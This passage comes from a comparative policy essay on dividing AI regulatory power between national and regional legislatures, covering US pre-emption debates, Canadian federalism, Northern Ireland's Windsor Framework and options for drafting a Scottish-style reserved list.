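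Federal law displaces, or pre-empts, state law when Congress says so, when federal rules leave no room for state ones, or when the two conflict. Congress must do this by regulating people and companies, because it cannot give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court struck down a federal statute on that ground in 2018 because it barred states from legalising sports betting. A statute that only told states to stop regulating AI might have the same defect. Congress could avoid it by giving companies a federal right to operate without state AI rules, much as it freed airlines from state control over fares in 1978.

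### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal AI rules in their place. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had objected. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

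The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the imitation of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn concluded that this protection was too weak. Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban probably still wanted pre-emption on better terms.

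President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order on 11 December 2025. An order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one relied on indirect pressure. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also told officials to draft a pre-emption bill. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and officials could add other exemptions.

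The main lawsuits so far do not depend on pre-emption, because there is no general federal AI statute for a state law to conflict with. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, again relying partly on free speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one the next month. In Scotland, a company in xAI's position could also argue that a law concerned a reserved matter. That argument alone would probably defeat a law like Colorado's, since equal opportunities are reserved.

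### State laws on frontier models

Two states have passed laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

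New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature had passed a tougher version, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. It still differs from that law in giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creating a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

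Holyrood probably could not pass either law, because the reservations that apply to a safety-testing rule would apply to both. The two laws also suggest how states keep their rules similar without a federal statute. New York moved its rules closer to California's, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both deadlines. California's law, SB 53, lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. But it bars the state's own cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

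### Pre-emption bills and reserved lists

The most detailed recent proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would suspend state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Leading House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

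The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the 2025 moratorium divide power in opposite ways. The moratorium started from a general ban on state AI laws and listed the exceptions, so states would have kept only the powers the text named. Within the field of AI, that is a conferred-powers model, and a state law on a new problem would have had to fit an exception. The Obernolte-Trahan draft is closer to a reserved list. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would pre-empt state laws related to AI development. That would leave the states most rules on how people and organisations use AI.

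As in Scotland, the wording matters more than the label. Suppose a state required employers to use only hiring software that had passed a bias test. The duty would fall on employers as users of the software, but developers would have to change their products to keep those customers. A court would have to decide whether the rule "related to" development, and would face the same difficulty as Scottish courts do when they apply the purpose test.

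The draft has two features with no equivalent in Schedule 5. It expires after three years, so Congress would have to decide again, while a Scottish reservation lasts until it is changed. It also combines the ban on state laws with federal duties on the main developers, whereas Westminster can reserve a subject and then leave it unregulated, as it largely has with general-purpose models.

Congress had not passed any pre-emption bill by early December 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick route to a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September the only measure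 with a plausible chance of passing before the elections dealt with AI's effect on electricity bills.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard. A bill that only blocked state laws is now unlikely to pass, given how House Democrats received the June draft. A federal standard with real duties for developers has a better chance, and the debate would then be over whether states could go further. Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

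### Canada

Canada's Constitution Act 1867 gives the federal Parliament one list of subjects and the provinces another. The provincial list includes "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts, employment, consumer dealings and private law within a province. Parliament also has a general power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada on subjects outside the provincial list. The residual power therefore formally belongs to the centre, whereas in Scotland it belongs to the devolved parliament. In 1932 the London judges who then heard Canada's final appeals relied partly on this general power to place radio, which neither list mentioned, under federal control.

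In practice, "property and civil rights" is so broad that few new subjects fall entirely outside the provincial list. Canadian courts also accept that one subject can have both a federal and a provincial aspect (the double aspect doctrine). For example, Parliament makes drunk driving a crime, and the provinces suspend drivers' licences for the same conduct. Federal and provincial laws on the same subject both apply unless it is impossible to obey both or the provincial law frustrates the federal law's purpose. In either case, the federal law prevails to the extent of the conflict.

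Two recent decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada suggest how far Parliament could go on AI. The earlier one concerned the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017. The Act made it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or to reveal the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service, or to use the results without written consent. Quebec argued that the Act regulated insurance and employment contracts, which are provincial matters. Quebec's Court of Appeal agreed and, unusually, so did the federal government's lawyers.

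In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four. Three of the majority saw it as protecting people's control over their genetic information and preventing discrimination, and the other two saw it as protecting health. All five classed it as criminal law, which in Canada requires a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose such as preventing harm to the public. The four dissenting judges saw the Act as regulating contracts.

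As in *Christian Institute*, the result depended on how judges described the law's purpose. But the Canadian majority let the federal Parliament legislate in a field that the provinces normally control, without taking that field away from them. By the same reasoning, Canada's Parliament could probably ban a harmful use of AI, such as secretly inferring a job applicant's health from their voice, while the provinces kept their own rules on hiring. The criminal law power is better suited to bans than to licences, audits and detailed standards, so it would be a weak basis for a complete AI regime.

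The 2021 decision concerned a federal Act of 2018 that set a minimum national price on greenhouse gas emissions. The federal scheme applied only in provinces whose own pricing was too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the Act, but the court upheld it by six votes to three because it found the subject was a matter of "national concern" under the peace, order and good government power.

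Chief Justice Richard Wagner set out a demanding test. The subject must matter to Canada as a whole and be distinct from subjects that the provinces control. The provinces must also be unable to deal with it themselves, because one province's failure to act would cause serious harm outside its borders. The court then weighs the benefit of federal power against the effect on the provinces. A finding of national concern gives Parliament permanent power over the subject, so the majority defined the subject in this case narrowly, as minimum standards for carbon prices rather than emissions in general.

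Safety standards for general-purpose models fit this test fairly well. A model released in Toronto could cause harm in every province, and strict rules in Quebec would achieve little if a developer could move to a province with none. AI as a whole would probably fail the test, because it covers too many subjects that the provinces already control. In 1992, the court similarly declined to treat the environment as one subject belonging to either level of government.

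The carbon scheme also combined national minimum standards with provincial choice, which Schedule 5 rarely allows. A province could design its own system and keep the federal one out as long as its prices were high enough. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses works similarly. The federal government can exempt organisations from it for activity within a province that has a "substantially similar" law, as it has in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia.

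### AI laws in Canada

The Canadian government introduced a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and made some seriously harmful conduct a crime. Its two stated purposes were to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm. These seem to have been chosen to fit the federal government's constitutional powers over trade and criminal law. No court considered whether those powers were enough to support the Act. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and its unfinished bills.

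The government elected that April did not revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in 2025 that he wanted to focus on adoption and avoid heavy regulation. The remaining federal measures were a 2023 voluntary code for developers of generative AI, a safety research institute, and a 2019 directive on automated decisions by federal departments. The directive requires departments to grade each system by its likely impact and apply stricter safeguards to those with higher grades. It is an internal rule, so it does not bind businesses or provinces.

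Quebec's law is stricter. Since September 2023, a business in Quebec that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision must tell the person concerned. If asked, it must explain the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and it must let the person put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Similar rules apply to public bodies. Businesses that break the privacy law can be fined up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

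Ontario has narrower rules. A 2024 Act lets the province require public bodies to disclose their use of AI and manage its risks, but leaves most of the detail to regulations. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have also had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen or assess applicants.

Holyrood could not pass Quebec's rule for businesses or Ontario's rule on job advertisements, because data protection and employment are reserved. Canada's provinces can regulate private companies' use of AI mainly because their listed powers include private law and employment, and which legislature holds the residual power matters much less.

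### Northern Ireland's three lists

The Northern Ireland Act 1998 divides subjects into three groups. "Excepted" matters, such as defence and immigration, belong to Westminster, and the Northern Ireland Assembly can legislate on them only in a minor way. "Transferred" matters are everything the Act does not list, and the Assembly can legislate on them freely, as Holyrood can on devolved matters. The Assembly can also legislate on "reserved" matters if the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a UK minister, consents to the bill.

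"Reserved" therefore means different things in Belfast and Edinburgh. Data protection and internet services are reserved in both places, but the Assembly could pass a law on automated decisions if the minister agreed, while Holyrood would first need a section 30 order to change its powers. The advantage of Northern Ireland's reserved category for AI is that the centre can approve one regional law without giving up the whole subject. But a minister can refuse for political reasons, so the region's power depends on who holds the office.

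The lists also cover different subjects. Employment and equal opportunities are transferred in Northern Ireland, so the Assembly could require every private employer to audit its hiring software for bias, a rule Holyrood probably could not make. In *The UK-EU reset and the role of devolution*, a research paper for the Assembly, Anurag Deb (2026) argues more generally that uneven devolution complicates UK alignment with EU law, because the same policy can be devolved in one nation and not in another.

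### The EU AI Act in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has a land border with the Republic of Ireland, an EU member. To avoid checks there after Brexit, the UK and the EU agreed that many EU laws on goods would continue to apply in Northern Ireland. Annex 2 of the Windsor Framework, the current version of this agreement, lists the laws.

If the EU amends or replaces a law on the list, the new version normally applies in Northern Ireland automatically, but only a few provisions of the EU's AI Act of 2024 amended or replaced listed laws. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* page identifies them as Articles 103 to 107 and 109. The rest of the Act was new law, which, as the UK Government (2024) told the Assembly that July, could apply only if the UK and the EU agreed in the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, which oversees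 the Brexit terms.

The European Commission proposed such an agreement on 24 March 2025. Ryan Donnelly, in *European Commission advances view that AI Act applies in Northern Ireland*, describes a draft covering products and related services. Under that draft, the Act would apply to AI that controls a lift, but not to software that a Belfast council uses to assess housing applications.

UK ministers took more than a year and a half to agree. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the plan would apply the Act "to a limited extent" and that the government was still assessing it. The government had still not decided in August. On 10 November the committee adopted a decision on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The Cabinet Office's page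 for *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026) lists it as adding a new EU act to Annex 2. Such decisions bind the UK and the EU and have the same legal effect as the Brexit withdrawal treaty, according to the committee's *Decision No 4/2026* (2026), which concerns goods made with forced labour.

The UK has thus accepted EU rules on AI in one part of its territory while Great Britain has no general AI law. Machinery is an early test, because EU machinery law was already on the list. In July 2026 the EU moved its AI safety requirements for machines out of the AI Act and into its Machinery Regulation. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the Commission must write the AI requirements into the regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028, and they will take effect directly in Northern Ireland.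 They cover a machine only if EU law already requires outside testing for that kind of machine and its AI either performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing. AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience is exempt.

The department expects few machines to meet these conditions at present. It also notes that most UK machinery firms sell to the EU and will follow the EU rules anyway. Great Britain will continue to accept machines that meet EU safety requirements, so a manufacturer in Belfast can sell the same machine in Dublin, Belfast and Birmingham. The rules mainly burden firms in Great Britain that want to sell in Northern Ireland but not in the EU, because they must meet requirements that do not apply at home.

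This is the opposite of how a Scottish AI rule on goods would work. The Leeds toymaker could ignore a Scottish audit requirement, but it would have to follow EU toy safety law when selling in Belfast. If the AI in its toy counted as high-risk, it would also have to meet the EU's AI rules there. So the UK can operate different rules for AI in products inside one state. It has done so by accepting checks and paperwork on some goods that cross the Irish Sea, and the arrangement has been among the most bitterly disputed parts of Brexit.

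Opinions differ on how much the AI decision will matter to businesses, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. When the Commission made its proposal, the lawyer Barry Scannell warned in Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* that firms there would probably face stricter regulation than their competitors in Great Britain. But he called the move "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms, since companies that planned to sell AI products in the EU had to comply anyway. The burden is likely to be heaviest for small firms that sell only within the UK.

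### Who decides for Northern Ireland?

Northern Ireland's politicians have some say over these EU laws, but not the final decision. When the EU amends a law on the list, 30 members of the Assembly from at least two parties can ask the UK Government to stop the new version from applying, a procedure known as the Stormont Brake. The new version must differ significantly from the old law and have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. For a wholly new EU law, the UK must normally wait for the Assembly to vote in favour with support from both unionists and nationalists. The exceptions are exceptional circumstances and laws that would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland (Anurag Deb and McManus, 2026, *European Commission Work Programme 2027*).

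The second exception gives ministers wide discretion. Parallel Parliament's *Windsor Framework Decisions* (2025) records that they used it to add four EU laws in April 2025. The AI Act's product rules, however, seem likely to create some new border unless few products are affected or Great Britain plans to adopt similar rules.

Ministers also have the last word on the Stormont Brake. In November 2026, 34 Assembly members tried to use it against changes to EU customs law, but the Secretary of State, Chris Bryant, refused because he did not think the request met all the conditions (*Stormont Brake*, 2026). The machinery changes did not reach that stage. The Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee found in its *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they would not significantly affect everyday life. The committee surveyed businesses and the public for ten days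 in August and received no replies. Its only consultation response was an email from the data protection regulator. The lack of replies may mean that the rules are harmless, or that few firms had heard of them.

The Northern Ireland Assembly helps decide whether EU rules apply there but does not write them. Holyrood would be in a similar position if Westminster passed a detailed AI law and asked for its consent.

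### Do differing laws raise costs or produce better rules?

There is little direct evidence for AI because the main state laws are so new. California's frontier AI law has applied for less than a year, and New York's has not yet taken effect. Research on privacy, trade and public health gives some idea of what to expect.

The largest cost estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. In 2022 it calculated that if all 50 states had their own privacy laws, businesses would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year to comply with the laws of states other than their own. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of that. These projections depend on how much compliance work a company can reuse from one state to the next. AI developers may be able to reuse a lot of it, since a developer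 that has tested a model and written a safety plan for California has done most of what New York requires.

Economists have estimated the cost of internal trade barriers more directly in Canada. In a 2019 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Jorge Alvarez, Ivo Krznar and Trevor Tombe compared actual trade between provinces with the trade a model predicts from distance and economic size. They estimated that removing the barriers that geography does not explain would raise GDP per person by about 4%. That is a large gain, but the estimate is for trade in goods and covers every kind of difference between provinces, including professional licences and trucking rules, so it does not show that differing rules on software would cost a similar amount.

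The best evidence on benefits comes from policies that some places adopted before others, because researchers can use the latecomers for comparison. In the early 2000s, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009 and found in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. Every state had such a law by 2018, but Congress never passed a general one. If Congress had blocked state laws in 2003 while it considered the matter, there might still be none.

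Scotland, for example, introduced a minimum price for alcohol in May 2018, and England did not. Grant Wyper and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the policy had cut deaths directly caused by alcohol in Scotland by 13.4% by the end of 2020. They compared the trend in Scotland before and after the change, and used England to allow for anything that affected both countries. Wales introduced a minimum price in 2020.

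These examples worked partly because researchers could count the outcome. AI laws often aim to prevent rare disasters or subtle unfairness, which are much harder to count. Even compliance can be hard to measure, as with New York City's law on hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had published a bias audit and 13 had posted the required notice. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether it covers their software. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that city officials had already checked. The officials had found one possible violation, and the auditors found at least 17.

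The law worked poorly, but other legislatures can now avoid the same loophole. A national law with the same flaw would have failed across the whole country. Similarly, Colorado could replace its discrimination law after two years of complaints from businesses without affecting any other state.

On this evidence, the case for regional variation is strongest for rules on how organisations use AI, because the effects appear locally and other regions can copy what works. It is weakest for rules on the design of general-purpose models, because a developer is likely to build one product for every market, so the strictest large jurisdiction may in effect set the rule for the rest. California can set rules in this way because it has about 39 million people and many of the leading companies. Scotland has about 5.5 million people, and a developer that disliked its rules could stop selling there.

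## How would a reserved list have to be drafted to work for AI?

A country that copied the Scottish model today could choose to reserve AI by name, leave it off the reserved list, reserve only the development and release of general-purpose models, or set national minimum standards that regions may exceed.

### Which level should regulate?

The economist Wallace Oates set out the usual argument for local control in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). People in different regions want different levels of a public service, so letting each region set its own level will leave them at least as well off as a single national level would. The argument holds only if the service costs no more to provide locally and its effects stay inside the region.

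AI meets these conditions only in some cases. A hospital's rules on chatbot advice affect its own patients and take little work to write. Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities requires scarce specialists, and a model that helps someone make a weapon can harm people anywhere. Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey proposed a similar test for pollution in 1996. Under their "matching principle", the level of government that controls a harm depends on the size of the area it affects.

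Another argument for national rules is that regions might weaken their standards to attract companies. Richard Revesz argued in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) that this fear is exaggerated in environmental law, because a state that accepts more pollution in exchange for jobs has to live with the pollution. His argument works fairly well for hospital software but badly for general-purpose models, because the region that hosted a developer would get the jobs while people everywhere shared the risk.

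Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), urged Congress to pre-empt state laws to protect a national market. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is not about federalism, but its argument favours local control of uses. It argues that whether an AI output is harmful usually depends on the context, which the developer often cannot see.

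### A triage chatbot

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot across the country. A regional health service buys access to it, trains it further on past calls, and uses it to decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or advice. The chatbot tells a caller with chest pain to rest at home.

Rules on the model, medical devices, patient data, the network and clinical use could all apply. The table is for a hypothetical country that has copied Scotland's purpose test and its reservations of data protection, product safety and telecommunications, and has left health to the regions.

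| | AI reserved by name | AI left unlisted | Models reserved | National minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | National | Depends on the rule's purpose | National | National; regions may add |
| Device | National | National | National | National; regions may add only if the product safety entry allows it |
| Patient data | National | National | National | National |
| Network | National | National | National | National |
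| Clinical use | Region for general care rules, national for rules about AI | Region | Region | Region, above the national minimum |
| Main gap or clash | No AI-specific care rules until the national parliament acts | No clear authority over the general safety of models | Region can find a fault but cannot order the developer to correct it | Regional and national duties may conflict |

The device rules leave a gap under all four drafts. The company sells a general-purpose product and may tell customers not to use it for medical decisions, so it may not count as the maker of a medical device. The rules may not cover the health service's changes to the software either, because it made them only for its own patients, and device rules in Great Britain have mostly applied to devices that someone places on the market. If product safety is reserved, the region probably cannot fill this gap directly,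 but it can still control how staff use the software.

### Reserving AI by name

> Artificial intelligence, including the development, supply and use of AI systems.

The case for this entry is that it would make clear which legislature was in charge. Developers would deal with one legislature, the country would have one position in international talks, and no dangerous system would fall between two entries. The entry would also cover new kinds of AI without amendment.

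But the entry would split the rules on clinical use oddly. The region could still require a nurse to speak to every caller with chest pain, because that is a general rule about patient care. It probably could not ban refusing someone an ambulance on a chatbot's advice alone, although both rules would protect the same caller. Regional drafters would learn to regulate AI through rules that don't mention it, and courts would have to decide whether those rules were within the region's powers.

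The bigger weakness is that regions could not act even while the national parliament did nothing. In Scotland, an entry like this would have left patients with neither a UK rule nor a Scottish one. Supporters can reply that the national parliament can legislate at any time and let regional ministers make the detailed rules. The entry would be much easier to defend if the reservation lapsed after three years unless a national AI law was in force.

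### Leaving AI off the list

> No matter is reserved merely because a provision concerns artificial intelligence.

A reserved list that leaves AI out needs no clause to devolve it, but a clause stating that AI is not reserved would stop courts from reading an entry such as "internet services" so widely that it covered most AI.

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made the best-known argument against writing separate law for a technology in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Lawyers handle cases about horse sales, races and kicks with the general law on sales, licences and injuries, and he thought the same approach would suit the internet. Applied to AI, this means that whoever regulates medicine, lending or policing should also regulate the use of AI in that field. The reserved list would not mention AI, so it would not go out of date, and regions could act in devolved fields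 as soon as a problem appeared.

This works well for the health service, which would follow regional rules on clinical use. It works less well for the model, because a rule requiring developers to test for general reliability could fall on either side of the purpose test. The division of powers would be least certain for the systems that may carry the greatest risk, and it would take a court case to settle it.

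Supporters would answer that courts already apply the purpose test to every other subject and have rarely struck down Scottish laws. They could add that Westminster may legislate on devolved matters, so it could fill any gap in the regulation of models itself. Other countries might not give their national parliament this power. In a federation where regions had exclusive power over unlisted subjects, the national parliament could be unable to regulate models at all.

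### Reserving general-purpose models

The list could reserve the development and release of general-purpose AI models to the national legislature, with an exception for the use of AI systems, including conditions that a public authority sets for its own use.

This draft follows the economic theory most closely. One national body would test each model once, and regions would decide how their hospitals and schools used it. Scotland already handles medicines in roughly this way. A UK regulator licenses a drug, a Scottish committee advises whether the health service should pay for it, and doctors choose who gets it.

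The health service's further training is harder to place, because it might count as "development". One possible line comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, under which a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A health service would use far less than that. This threshold is a convenient legal boundary, but computing power is a poor measure of risk. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could remove many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary training data with no harmful content also weakened them, though less.

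Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the main objection to this draft. A model can pass every national test and still handle chest pain badly, and a region that discovered this could not order the developer to correct it. Supporters would reply that the region could stop using the chatbot and report the fault, as doctors report side effects of medicines to the national regulator. This would be a good answer only if the law required the national regulator to respond.

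### National minimum standards

> The subject-matter of the National AI Standards Act, except provision that adds to its requirements without modifying the Act.

The wording borrows from the equal opportunities entry in the *Scotland Act 1998*, which lets the Scottish Parliament add to the Equality Act for devolved public functions but not modify it. William Buzbee argued for such minimums in general in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007). A national minimum lets regions respond if the national standard is too weak, whereas a national maximum makes one legislature's mistake binding on everyone. People in a region that did nothing would still have the national protection.

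A stricter rule does not always protect people more. Suppose 1,000 people call the triage line and 50 need emergency care. The national standard requires the chatbot to identify at least 90% of them, or 45 people. The region requires 98%, or 49 people. To meet the regional standard, the chatbot has to be more cautious, so it wrongly sends 200 of the other callers to hospital instead of 100. Four more urgent patients get help, but another 100 people join the queue. A court would struggle to say whether the region had added to the national protection or weakened it.

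The same problem arises with records. A national rule might require hospitals to keep chatbot transcripts for two years so that investigators can study mistakes, while a region might want hospitals to delete them after six months to protect privacy.

Supporters could answer that the national Act should state which of its requirements are fixed and which ones regions may exceed, or that it should adopt Canada's rules on when a federal law prevails over a provincial one. These answers are fairly convincing for clinical use of AI but much less so for AI models, because the strictest large region could end up setting the rule for everyone.

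### Defining AI

Any entry that mentions AI needs a definition, or courts will supply one. The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a widely accepted definition in its Framework Convention on AI, which covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. This definition suits a treaty of broad principles, but in a reserved list it could take away the region's power over a hospital's appointment forecasts, a school's marking software and a council's spam filter.

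Jonas Schuett argued in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define a rule's scope, because existing definitions of it do not meet the basic requirements for legal definitions. He suggested defining the scope by the risks the rule is meant to reduce. A reserved list drafted this way would name an activity, such as releasing general-purpose models, instead of a technology.

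It would be better for the reserved list to describe what the models can do and to leave any numerical threshold to regulations. California's law, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. But a developer can now improve a model by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to that total, so a number in a constitutional list could be wrong within two years.

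In Part II of Schedule 5, each exception applies only to its own entry. If the AI entry exempted hospitals, the product safety entry could still block a regional rule on AI in hospitals. Some provisions in Part III avoid this problem by opening with the words "This Schedule does not reserve", which apply to every entry. A single sentence in that form could protect the regions' power over AI in public services, without the repeated exceptions that consumer advocacy needed.

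### References to other laws

Fixed-date references have caused trouble for the Scottish data protection entry, but moving references have a more serious drawback. If the list reserved "the subject-matter of the National AI Act as amended", the national parliament could end the regions' power over AI in schools by adding a chapter on classrooms to that Act. It could therefore change the constitutional boundary by ordinary law, without consulting anyone.

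References that track changes in another law are safer in exceptions than in reservations. The equal opportunities entry lets Holyrood require Scottish authorities to consider equality law as it stands "for the time being", so those duties can change when Westminster changes the law, without expanding the reservation.

The money laundering entry in the *Scotland Act 1998* reserves the subject-matter of a set of 1993 regulations, "but in relation to any type of business", so it also covers businesses that the regulations did not. An AI entry could similarly refer to a national Act as it stood on a fixed date, "but in relation to any kind of model". If the Act later changed substantially, an order approved by both parliaments could substitute a later date.

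### Regulators and testing capacity

A regional health service that uses a chatbot will probably want the national regulator to retest it after each major update. A Scottish-style list might not let the regional legislature require this, since Holyrood cannot give duties to reserved bodies such as Ofcom, and a new AI regulator could easily be reserved too.

The two governments faced a related problem over assisted dying and changed the reserved list in 2026 to deal with it. The change let Holyrood empower Scottish ministers to choose the substances and devices, but only with a UK minister's agreement. Holyrood could also let the UK minister regulate them, but could not impose a duty on the minister. The Scottish Affairs Committee called the arrangement "in effect, circular", because the UK minister kept the final say over powers that had nominally moved to Holyrood. The UK Government could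 name only one earlier Scottish Act that had given UK ministers power to make regulations, a 2016 Act on bankruptcy.

UK ministers defended keeping control on practical grounds, saying that separate rules would force the UK's medicines and devices regulator to monitor and enforce two systems. The same concern would apply to AI, where a national laboratory that took instructions from several regional parliaments might have little time left for its own priorities.

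Testing skills are also scarce. The UK Government relies on its AI Security Institute, which, according to a Lords answer of July 2026, gives it the best understanding of what new models can do. A region of five million people would find it very hard to build an equivalent. This is a reason to share test results, but it does not require national control over every use. The health service could check the chatbot itself fairly cheaply by running last year's calls through it and comparing its answers with what happened to the patients. It would need the national results to know what else to look for, and the developer might want to keep them confidential. The law should therefore let regional authorities see the results without publishing them.

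### Treaties

Scotland's list reserves international relations but not "observing and implementing international obligations". The UK Government can therefore negotiate an AI treaty, and the Scottish Parliament can implement it in devolved areas.

The Framework Convention, which the UK signed in September 2024, would use this division. It applies in full to AI used by public authorities and by private companies acting for them. Each country must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but may choose how. The convention largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and excludes national defence altogether. Its strictest duties therefore fall on hospitals, councils and police forces, which regions often run. The triage chatbot would be well within its scope, but the developer's work before release mostly would not.

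Reserving AI by name would remove the region's power to apply the convention to AI in its own hospitals, because the exception for implementing treaties belongs to the foreign affairs paragraph and does not override other entries. The other three drafts would leave that power largely intact.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit its division of powers, as long as the central government is bound. The central government must then inform the regions, "with its favourable opinion", of the rules that they control. Canada, which signed in February 2025 according to the Treaty Database, could use this clause. The UK is not a federation, so it probably could not, and it would be responsible under international law if a Scottish hospital broke the rules.

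If a treaty on AI required action in a devolved area, a UK minister could order Scottish ministers to take it under section 58 of the Scotland Act, which can include introducing a bill. MSPs could still vote the bill down, and Westminster would then have to pass the law itself. A country whose national parliament could not legislate in devolved areas would need to agree on implementation with its regions before ratifying the treaty.

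None of this has been urgent so far. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. When a peer asked in the Lords on 23 June 2026 when the UK would ratify, the minister gave no date and said that countries had broad discretion over how to implement the convention, including through regulation by sector. When the UK signed, the Ministry of Justice promised to work with the devolved administrations, according to the Law Gazette.

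### How quickly can a list change?

The assisted dying order is the best recent test because it was the first section 30 order in a decade. The Scottish Affairs Committee counted 16 between 1999 and 2015 and none in the ten years after that. The assisted dying order also had advantages that an AI order might not, because it was short and both governments were neutral on the policy.

Liam McArthur, a Liberal Democrat MSP, introduced the bill in March 2024. On 30 September 2024 the Scottish Government told Holyrood that the bill was outside its competence, mainly because of the clause on substances and devices. Neither government had much reason to hurry until MSPs backed the bill's general principles in May 2025. UK ministers laid the draft order on 17 December 2025. Holyrood's health committee recommended approval on 2 February 2026, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Assisted Dying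 for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* (2026), and both Houses at Westminster debated the order on 10 February. The order appears to have become law on 10 March and taken effect the next day, according to the UK Parliament's *Scotland Act 1998 (Modification of Schedule 5) Order 2026* (2026).

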